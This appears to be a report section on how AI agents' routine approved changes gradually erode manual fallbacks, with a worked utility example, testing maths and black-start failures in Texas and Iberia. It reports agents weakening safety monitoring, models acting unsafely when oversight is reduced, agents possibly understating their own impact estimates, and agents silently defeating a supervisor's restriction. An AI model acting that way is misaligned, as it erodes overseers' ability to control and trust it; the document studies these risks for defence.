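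Turner and colleagues described the same problem with an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next. With their usual settings, the penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. The simplest version of their agent failed a test of this kind.

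Both research groups addressed this by having the agent predict what would happen if it took an action and what would happen if it didn't, assuming it did nothing further in either case. A forecast made in March would show the certificate expiring only if the agent turned off renewal, so the agent would be penalized in March for turning it off.

However, forecasting does not encourage an agent to repair the damage. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The agent is penalized once for what might happen because the door is open. After that, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. Likewise, an agent that stopped the utility's nightly printout to repair the printer would have no reason to start it again.

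### When doing nothing does harm

Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline so that an agent receives no penalty for doing nothing. That is sensible for a robot crossing a factory floor, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash. They considered choosing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

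Looking after a fallback is more like driving than like crossing a factory floor, although the crash takes months. Certificates expire and telephone lists go out of date unless somebody keeps working on them. The total fall in readiness therefore has two parts:

total fall = losses from the agent's actions + losses that would have happened anyway

If the agent's actions lower readiness by 20 points over a year and neglect lowers it by another 25, a perfect record of the actions will account for only 20 of the 45 points lost.

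The size of each part depends on the definition of "doing nothing". Lindner and colleagues note that an early proposal compared the world with one where nobody had ever deployed the agent. Later work compared it with one where the agent was present but idle. Suppose a technician renewed the utility's certificates until an agent took over. The certificate would lapse if the agent were idle, so the later definition doesn't count the lapse as an effect of the agent. The earlier definition does, because the technician would have renewed the certificate if the utility had never deployed the agent. The earlier definition suits fallbacks better, but it becomes more speculative every year because somebody has to guess what the technician would have done.

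These penalties have not transferred easily to today's agents. The exact reachability calculation compares every pair of states, which is practical only in very small simulated worlds. Researchers scaled up attainable utility preservation in 2020, but Lindner and colleagues still found it hard to choose how strong to make a penalty. The agent does nothing if the penalty is too strong, and the side effects return if it is too weak. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concluded that even defining low impact remained a problem.

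According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing the agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to these agents by having several overseers score each action against a cautious default.

Predicting the consequences of actions does not reliably make agents safer either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving agents these predictions lowered one safety score by 3.4 points for the model Qwen3.5-27B and raised it by 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Making the predictions binding raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score by 5.8 points but made the agent less useful.

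### Scoring dependency and reversibility

An agent could also protect a fallback by recognising the danger on its own. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for this kind of judgement in *AURA-Eval*. They took 157 recorded tasks, altered one aspect of the risk at a time, then stopped each recording at a risky decision and asked the model for its next step. A panel of three AI judges scored the answers to the resulting 1,249 items.

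Two of the six aspects of risk are directly relevant to fallbacks. *System dependency* is how many other systems or people rely on what the agent is about to change. For example, more people rely on a company-wide email template than on a personal draft. *Reversibility* is how fully anyone could undo the change.

The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases where they could safely do what the user had asked, and in 27 to 40 per cent of cases where they could not and had to refuse, ask or suggest an alternative. In the harder cases, the average rates were highest when the researchers weakened oversight (60 per cent) or increased the number of people or things affected (57 per cent). Rates were lower when they changed dependency or reversibility.

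Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect turned 45 of 86 previously safe responses into unsafe ones. Agents can also weaken oversight themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

AURA-Eval can show whether a model takes care with something others depend on, if the recording contains evidence that they do. An idle fallback leaves little such evidence, because nobody uses the paper manual until the software fails. Shang and colleagues also score only the next decision, which they note does not measure how an agent's decisions compound over a whole task.

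### The missing long-run experiment

Neither AURA-Eval nor Waghmare and Sufi's replay measures what happens to a fallback over a long run of agent actions. The earlier tests of side-effect penalties used simulated tasks of about 20 steps. None of these studies started with a working fallback, let agents make approved changes for months, and then used the fallback for real work. They therefore don't estimate how quickly agents degrade fallbacks, or how much any approval rule slows that degradation.

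Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose an experiment that they have not run but that other researchers could adapt. In it, AI agents run deliveries under a supervisor who can close a region by withholding new routes to it. Over time, the agents learn to store old routes and to repair broken connections with one another. The next time the supervisor closes the region, vehicles keep going there, even though every agent has stayed within its permissions and nobody has switched the restriction off. Deliveries and compliance look normal until then, so the failure appears only when the supervisor tries to use the restriction.

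Han and Boyle suggest keeping a list of the assumptions behind each restriction and of the events that should prompt a new check, such as an agent gaining the authority to dispatch vehicles. They would compare ways of managing the agents by making several copies of the same group, letting each develop differently, and then giving every copy the same order to restrict its activity.

Researchers could test a fallback in much the same way. They could build several copies of a simulated utility, give the agents in each a year's worth of clean-up requests under a different approval rule, and leave the agents idle in one additional copy. They would then switch off the dispatch software in every copy and record whether the dispatchers could send out a repair crew within an hour. The copy with idle agents would show how much readiness the utility loses even when the agents take no actions for a reviewer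 to check.

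## Measuring the total loss: a worked example and the evidence on drills

Without results from an experiment like that, any figure for how fast agents weaken a fallback is a guess. Invented figures are still useful for comparing rules, because a rule that misses a loss in a made-up example will probably miss it in a real utility too.

Suppose an AI agent runs dispatch at the electricity utility. It assigns the crews and manages the accounts, files and rosters that dispatching depends on. The paper routine is the fallback, and the dispatchers have just drilled it successfully, handling an afternoon of real faults on paper. Each of the six fallback conditions has a 98 per cent chance of holding when the software fails. If the conditions are independent, readiness, the chance that all six hold, is 0.98⁶, or about 89 per cent.

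Over the next year the agent makes the twelve changes in the table. Each has a sensible purpose and cuts readiness by 4 per cent of its current level. Under the utility's rule, a change goes to a person only if it would cut readiness by more than 5 percentage points.

| | Change | Condition affected | Loss (points) | Readiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print the crew list weekly instead of nightly, to save paper | Recent data | 3.5 | 85.0% |
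| 2 | Close all but one of the idle logins to the address database, for security | Access | 3.4 | 81.6% |
| 3 | Replace the yearly class on paper dispatch with a video, to free up staff | Trained people | 3.3 | 78.4% |
| 4 | Move the manual from the dispatch room to a shared drive, so that everyone has the same version | Current instructions | 3.1 | 75.2% |
| 5 | Service the radios once a year instead of twice, to cut costs | Working equipment | 3.0 | 72.2% |
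| 6 | Put the night duty manager on call instead of on site, because nights are quiet | Authority to switch | 2.9 | 69.3% |
| 7 | Require a code from a phone app to open the address database, for security | Access | 2.8 | 66.6% |
| 8 | Transfer an experienced dispatcher who asked to move | Trained people | 2.7 | 63.9% |
| 9 | Redraw the crew districts to shorten journeys, which makes the manual's list wrong | Current instructions | 2.6 | 61.3% |
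| 10 | Store the spare radios at a depot with more room | Working equipment | 2.5 | 58.9% |
| 11 | Copy new addresses to the old database monthly instead of daily, to reduce load | Recent data | 2.4 | 56.5% |
| 12 | Require two signatures to switch to paper, after a false alarm | Authority to switch | 2.3 | 54.3% |

No single change lowers readiness by as much as 5 points, so the agent makes all twelve without asking anyone, and readiness falls by 34 points to about 54 per cent. An auditor who examined the conditions separately might not be alarmed, because each has lost 4 per cent twice and is still about 90 per cent likely to hold. The fallback would still pass a drill slightly more often than not.

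Lowering the threshold to 3 points would not help much. A person would see the first five changes, while the fallback was still in fairly good condition. If they approved those, the last seven would go through unseen, because by then a 4 per cent cut amounts to less than 3 points.

### A limit on the total

Now suppose the utility adds a cumulative limit, so a person must approve any change that takes the total loss since the last successful drill above 10 points. The first change brings the total to 3.5 points and the second to 6.9. The third, replacing the class with a video, would bring it to 10.2, so the agent has to ask first, and the reviewer sees the two earlier changes alongside the request.

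The reviewer can now trade one change against another, which nobody would have thought to do while reviewing the video by itself. If the utility wants the video, it can resume printing the crew list every night, which brings the total back to 6.9 points.

The limit also creates work for reviewers. If the reviewer refuses the video, about 3.1 points of the allowance remain, and each of the other changes on the list would use 3.3, so a person would have to consider all of them until the utility repaired something or held another drill. That is ten requests out of twelve, so this saves little work compared with reviewing everything. However, most of what a dispatch agent does would not affect the paper routine and would use none of the allowance.

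The limit works only if its baseline stays at the last successful drill. If the software moved the baseline after every approval, including automatic ones, it would never record a total above 3.5 points, and the 10-point limit would be a looser version of the 5-point rule that had already failed.

Moving the baseline only when a person approves a change leads to the same result more slowly. The reviewer approves the third change, with readiness at 78 per cent, and further loss is measured from there. The measured loss passes 10 points again at the seventh and eleventh changes. If reviewers approve those too, readiness still ends at 54 per cent. Each reviewer has seen a fall of 10 to 12 points from a level that a colleague had accepted. With a fixed baseline, the reviewer of the seventh change would have seen a loss of 22 points.

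A successful drill is a better reason to restart the count, because it shows that the login, the radios and the crew list worked that day. It is weaker evidence about anything that varies from shift to shift. If three shifts in five have enough trained dispatchers, a drill on a random shift will have enough of them three times in five, and each success would let the agent use another 10 points. The utility therefore also needs a fixed minimum, such as 75 per cent, that applies however many drills succeed.

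The program that intercepts the agent's tool calls could keep the count across sessions. As with the running list in Regulatory Guide 1.174, everyone's changes would have to count towards the same total. If 3.5 points remain and two agents each request a 3-point change at the same moment, approving both would exceed the limit, so the program should deduct the points as soon as it approves the first.

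The person responsible for the fallback should estimate the loss, because an agent trained to finish clean-up tasks could complete more of them if its own estimates were low. A person should review any change for which nobody has estimated the loss.

### The login that expires

Suppose the limit works and the agent stops after two changes, with readiness at 82 per cent. One login to the address database remains, and its password, which lasts two years, expires in May. The probability that the access condition holds is then zero. Readiness is the product of that probability, 0.98⁵ and the earlier losses, so it is also zero.

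The count in May is 6.9 points, the same as in April, because nobody has changed anything. A longer or more detailed list of changes would not reveal the expired password, so somebody has to try the login to find it.

A state check does this directly. Every night, a small program could log in to the old database, look up a known address and alert the dispatch manager if the lookup failed. The program must use the dispatchers' login from a computer in the dispatch room, because an administrator's account might work when theirs did not. It should also run separately from the agent, since the fallback exists for when the agent fails.

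The check can also affect what it measures. Many systems close unused accounts, and a nightly login counts as use, so the check may keep open an account that would otherwise have closed. That is convenient for the utility, but the security team should know that a program is logging in.

State checks suit conditions that a program or a person can inspect in a minute, such as a certificate's expiry date or the age of a crew list. A drill is needed to find out whether four dispatchers can take a hundred calls, find the addresses and send the right crews, because state checks are much less useful for that.

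### Where the percentages would come from

The utility could measure some of the probabilities. If it rang 50 numbers on the crews' telephone list and 49 were right, it would estimate that 98 per cent of the list was correct. But with only 50 calls, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89 per cent to almost 100. To detect a fall from 98 per cent to 94 by the usual statistical standards, the utility would need nearly 400 calls before a change and another 400 after it.

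That is possible for telephone numbers but impractical for drills. Nobody will hold 800 drills to find out whether a second signature delays the switch to paper. The 4 per cent figures would therefore mostly be judgements, and errors in them would also add up. If each of the twelve changes actually reduced readiness by 2 per cent, it would end at about 70 per cent, or at about 42 per cent if each reduced it by 6 per cent.

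A cumulative limit can tolerate some of this error. If the true and estimated losses were both 2 per cent per change, the total would pass 10 points at the sixth change instead of the third. A change such as redrawing the crew districts is a greater danger, because its connection to the fallback is not obvious and somebody may estimate its loss at zero.

Counts are a simpler substitute. The utility could record how many valid logins open the address database, how many dispatchers have done a paper drill this year, and how many people on each shift may order the switch. It could also record how many radios worked when last turned on, how old the crew list is, and when somebody last checked the manual against the current districts. It would set a minimum count or a maximum age for each, and a change that crossed one of these limits would need a person's approval.

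In the example, a rule that the crew list must be less than two days old would have stopped the first change, and a minimum of two valid logins would have stopped the second. Neither rule requires anyone to estimate a probability. Counting the valid logins by testing each one, rather than by reading the number from a list of accounts, would also have revealed the expired password.

But counts don't show whether all the conditions are met at the same time. The utility could have two valid logins and eight practised dispatchers, and still fail one night because both logins belong to people on the day shift. Nor can the utility use counts to weigh one condition against another, such as whether a third login makes up for losing a dispatcher. For most organisations, these are smaller problems than relying on invented percentages.

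### How often to test

A silent failure lasts until somebody tests the thing that failed, so the time between tests matters as much as the failure rate. Suppose silent failures occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and only a test finds them. The utility tests every *T* years and repairs any failure at once. The chance that the fallback still works *t* years after a test is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over the whole interval gives the share of time it is down:

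share of time down = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ (λ*T*)

With one silent failure every two years on average, λ is 0.5.

| Time between tests | Share of time down | Chance of being down just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 48% | 78% |
| One year | 21% | 39% |
| Three months | 6% | 12% |
| One month | 2% | 4% |

The share depends only on λ*T*. When λ*T* is small, the share is roughly λ*T*/2, so halving the interval between tests roughly halves the time down. If agents make changes so quickly that silent failures rise from 0.5 to 2 a year, the utility will need quarterly tests to keep the share at the 21 per cent it had with yearly tests. It could instead schedule a test after a certain number of changes, so that tests become more frequent as agents make changes faster.

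Testing costs money, and a simple calculation shows when more of it stops being worthwhile. Let *c* be the cost of one test and *D* the yearly loss the organisation should expect if it had no working fallback. The cheapest interval is then approximately:

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (λ*D*))

In the report's opening example, one software failure in twenty years cost $2 million, so *D* is $100,000. The utility should hold a drill a little more than twice a year if each one costs $5,000, and about every ten weeks if each one costs $1,000.

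The formula assumes that a test finds every failure. Suppose the test cannot detect one in five silent failures, so that undetectable failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them has happened, whether the utility tests every month or every year. Power stations that are supposed to restart a dead grid have this problem, because their owners test them regularly but under conditions much easier than a real blackout.

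### Restarting a dead grid: Texas in 2021

Most large power stations need electricity to start, and normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid goes dead, operators depend on black-start plants, which can start without an outside supply. Each one sends power along a chosen line to a second station, which then starts. This creates islands of working network that the operators gradually enlarge and join together.

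In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left some Texans without power for days. The Texas grid did not collapse completely, so its operator, ERCOT, did not have to restart it. But ERCOT had 28 black-start resources for restarting the grid, all with natural gas as their main fuel, and 82 per cent of them had an outage or reduced output during the storm. The news story *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* takes these figures from a joint study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee the American grid.

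Eighty-two per cent of the 28 plants is 23. Some of those might still have managed a restart at reduced output, so the number that would have failed may be lower. But 23 plants in trouble is far too many to put down to bad luck. If each plant had a 30 per cent chance of trouble, independent of the others, 23 or more would be in trouble in about one storm in 60 million. The cold affected all of them at once, and so did anything that interrupted the gas supply.

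FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), written with NERC and the regional reliability bodies, examined how Texas chose and tested these plants. ERCOT had confirmed that it had enough of them using simulations that assumed gas would keep flowing to the plants throughout a blackout. But the gas industry needs electricity for its own equipment, so a blackout could cut off the fuel that the restart depended on. FERC found that the binding standard for restoration plans does not fully account for this dependence.

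The required test was also narrow. A plant had to start and put voltage on a dead bus, an unpowered conductor in a substation. It did not have to energise the line beyond the bus or start the next station, even though doing so is the purpose of a black start.

Some plants can burn oil as well as gas, and some of their owners kept enough oil on site to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours. That oil would be an independent source of fuel if the plant can start on it. The study therefore urged a test in which a plant starts entirely on its backup fuel. Starting on gas and then switching to oil would show only that the plant can keep running on oil.

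Staff may also lack practice in running an island. On a large grid, many stations share the work of keeping the frequency steady, but on a small island one plant usually has to do it alone. One transmission company told the study team that there was no verified list of plants that could do this, and that some generating companies were unfamiliar with it. In October 2023 the Texas utility commission approved a rule requiring owners to report whether their plants could do it.

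Another storm, Elliott, hit the eastern United States in December 2022. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 black-start units had outages during the storm, and that 119 of them burned gas. These counts do not give a failure rate, but they show that the problem was not limited to Texas.

NERC recommends checking these plants more often, perhaps every year or before each winter, and making sure the checks include parts that operators use only in a restart. Those parts can freeze without affecting ordinary output, so a plant that has run well all winter may still be unable to restart a grid. The study also recommends that owners check whether they could obtain a waiver of emission limits during a blackout, when the regulator they need to reach might be in another state. This check covers the authority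 condition, which starting the engines would not test.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a real blackout. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after voltage had risen too fast for operators to control, generators disconnected in a cascade and both countries lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to its *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's leaders came from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout.

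Portugal's two black-start plants both failed at first. According to ENTSO-E (2025), they succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, more than three and a half hours and nearly five hours after the blackout. An assessor would count both as working under a six-hour limit, but neither under the two-hour limit that the American standard sets for backup control centres.

In Spain, eight islands were running by 15:30, Power Peak Digest reports. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), in its account of the panel's final report, lists failed attempts to restart from local plants in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. The operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the public version of its own inquiry, says that several plants required to start unaided could not do so stably and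 joined the system only when voltage reached them from outside. It does not identify the plants, and "several" is too vague to turn into a failure rate.

Power Magazine reports that even after plants had started, operators struggled to keep islands stable because they could not control some of the renewable generation connected to them. A test with only the plant and a dead bus would not have revealed this, because no rooftop solar panels would have been connected. Voice communication also failed at some local distribution companies and generators, although the national grid operators' own systems kept working. According to the Spanish government, some distributors could not operate their substations remotely even after power had returned and had to send crews. Rogers's engineers had the same trouble when their core network went down.

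Restoration was still fairly quick. Portugal had its transmission grid back by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00, helped by power from France and Morocco. These connections were a second fallback that did not depend on local plants being able to start. Texas has less outside help, although FERC notes that some of its black-start plants can connect to neighbouring grids.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists black-start capability and testing among the main areas for improvement. The panel wants tests to cover running an island as well as starting, in different operating modes and with realistic demand, such as large pumps or batteries. It also recommends at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks, and joint training for everyone involved in a restart.

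The three events are good evidence that a plant can satisfy its testing rules and still not be ready for the emergency it exists for. They are weaker evidence that better drills would have prevented the failures. Showing that would require comparing plants with demanding tests to plants with easy ones in the same blackout. The closest evidence is a FERC finding that companies that tested and trained more than the rules required had used what they learned to correct their restoration plans. However, the study had only nine participants, and correcting a plan doesn't show that a restart would succeed.

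### Seventy-two hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would apply this kind of test to organisations that use AI. Each would have to prove that it could operate under stress for 72 hours without AI, with its current staff and tools. The most detailed version is for chemical plants, where AI may choose process settings and sort alarms.

The plant would first define when operators should switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. The triggers would include corrupted sensor data and pressure approaching the level at which the safety system shuts the plant down. Operators could also step in if they thought something looked wrong. The operator at the console could declare an emergency without waiting for the AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off. Afterwards the AI would return as an adviser, while people ran the plant and compared its suggestions with their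 own decisions.

The main measures are how long operators need to bring the plant under stable manual control, how many errors they make without AI, and what share of staff have taken part in a drill. The suggested target for reaching stable manual control is 30 minutes. The proposal would also track how often people overrule the AI, but a low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that operators have stopped thinking for themselves or that the AI is usually right.

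A 72-hour drill covers nine eight-hour shifts, so it would involve most of the crews, whereas an afternoon's drill tests only one. It is also long enough for information to go out of date and for people to get tired. But it would not have been long enough for Nova Scotia Power, which needed its manual meter readers for months.

The proposal does not estimate its costs, so here is another invented example. Suppose AI earns a plant an extra $10,000 a day, and the plant needs two more operators on every shift, at $600 each, when the AI is off. A 72-hour drill would cost about $41,000 and a two-hour drill about $1,100, so the plant could hold 36 short drills for the price of one long one. Short drills would reveal an expired login or a forgotten procedure much sooner, so a plant could reasonably hold them every month or two and run the full 72-hour drill once every few years.

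There are no field results either. The proposal's main illustration is an imagined exercise in which a crew expects to stabilise a distillation column within half an hour but takes considerably longer. That is plausible, but a real crew might do better. In most documented plants, AI still works on top of an ordinary control system that operators can use directly. Exceptions include a 35-day trial by two Japanese companies, Yokogawa and JSR, in which AI controlled part of a chemical plant.

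Chemical plants may not be the best place to start long drills. They have independent safety systems that can shut a process down without AI or human help, and if a shutdown is cheap enough, the owner may not need three days of manual operation. The case for a long drill is stronger in a hospital that uses AI to sort alarms and test results, because it cannot send all its patients home while engineers repair the AI. But the hospital would have to run the drill one ward at a time, with the AI still available in case a patient was in danger.

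### What recent rules require

Regulators and expert bodies have asked for several kinds of fallback test. The table compares some of the requirements and recommendations from 2025 and 2026 with the older American standard for control centres.

| Source of the test | Binding? | What has to work | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American control-centre standard, 2017 | Yes | Running the grid from the backup centre for two hours | Every year |
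| Australian emergency-call code, 2025 | Yes | A range of phones on all three mobile networks | Twice a year |
| NERC's recommendations, 2025 | No | Starting a plant on its backup fuel | For example, yearly or before winter |
| ENTSO-E panel's recommendations, 2026 | No | Starting without the grid and running an island | Every three years |
| 72-hour proposal, 2026 | No | Running without AI for three days | No interval given |

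The binding tests in the table are the easier ones to carry out. A laboratory can try a phone on three networks without disturbing anyone, and a grid operator can run its backup centre while the main one stands by. A realistic restart test takes a power station out of normal service and may need an isolated piece of the network, so it costs more and carries some risk. Where a winter test is impractical, NERC would accept a tabletop exercise, which could find a missing instruction but not a frozen valve.

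Accounts of the European recommendation differ on what should prompt a test between the regular ones. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) says that plants should test after a major event, while Digital Substation says after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. The second trigger would be much more useful against gradual decay, because it would prompt a test before an emergency exposed the problem. Power Magazine describes the tests as mandatory, but also reports that the panel called all its recommendations voluntary. National regulators would have to turn them into rules.

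At the failure rate in the utility example, a plant tested every three years would be out of order 48 per cent of the time. If it failed silently only once in twenty years on average, the figure would be about 7 per cent, which might be acceptable for a grid with several such plants and a connection to France. A regulator could estimate the real rate by recording how many plants fail each round of tests, and shorten the interval if too many do.
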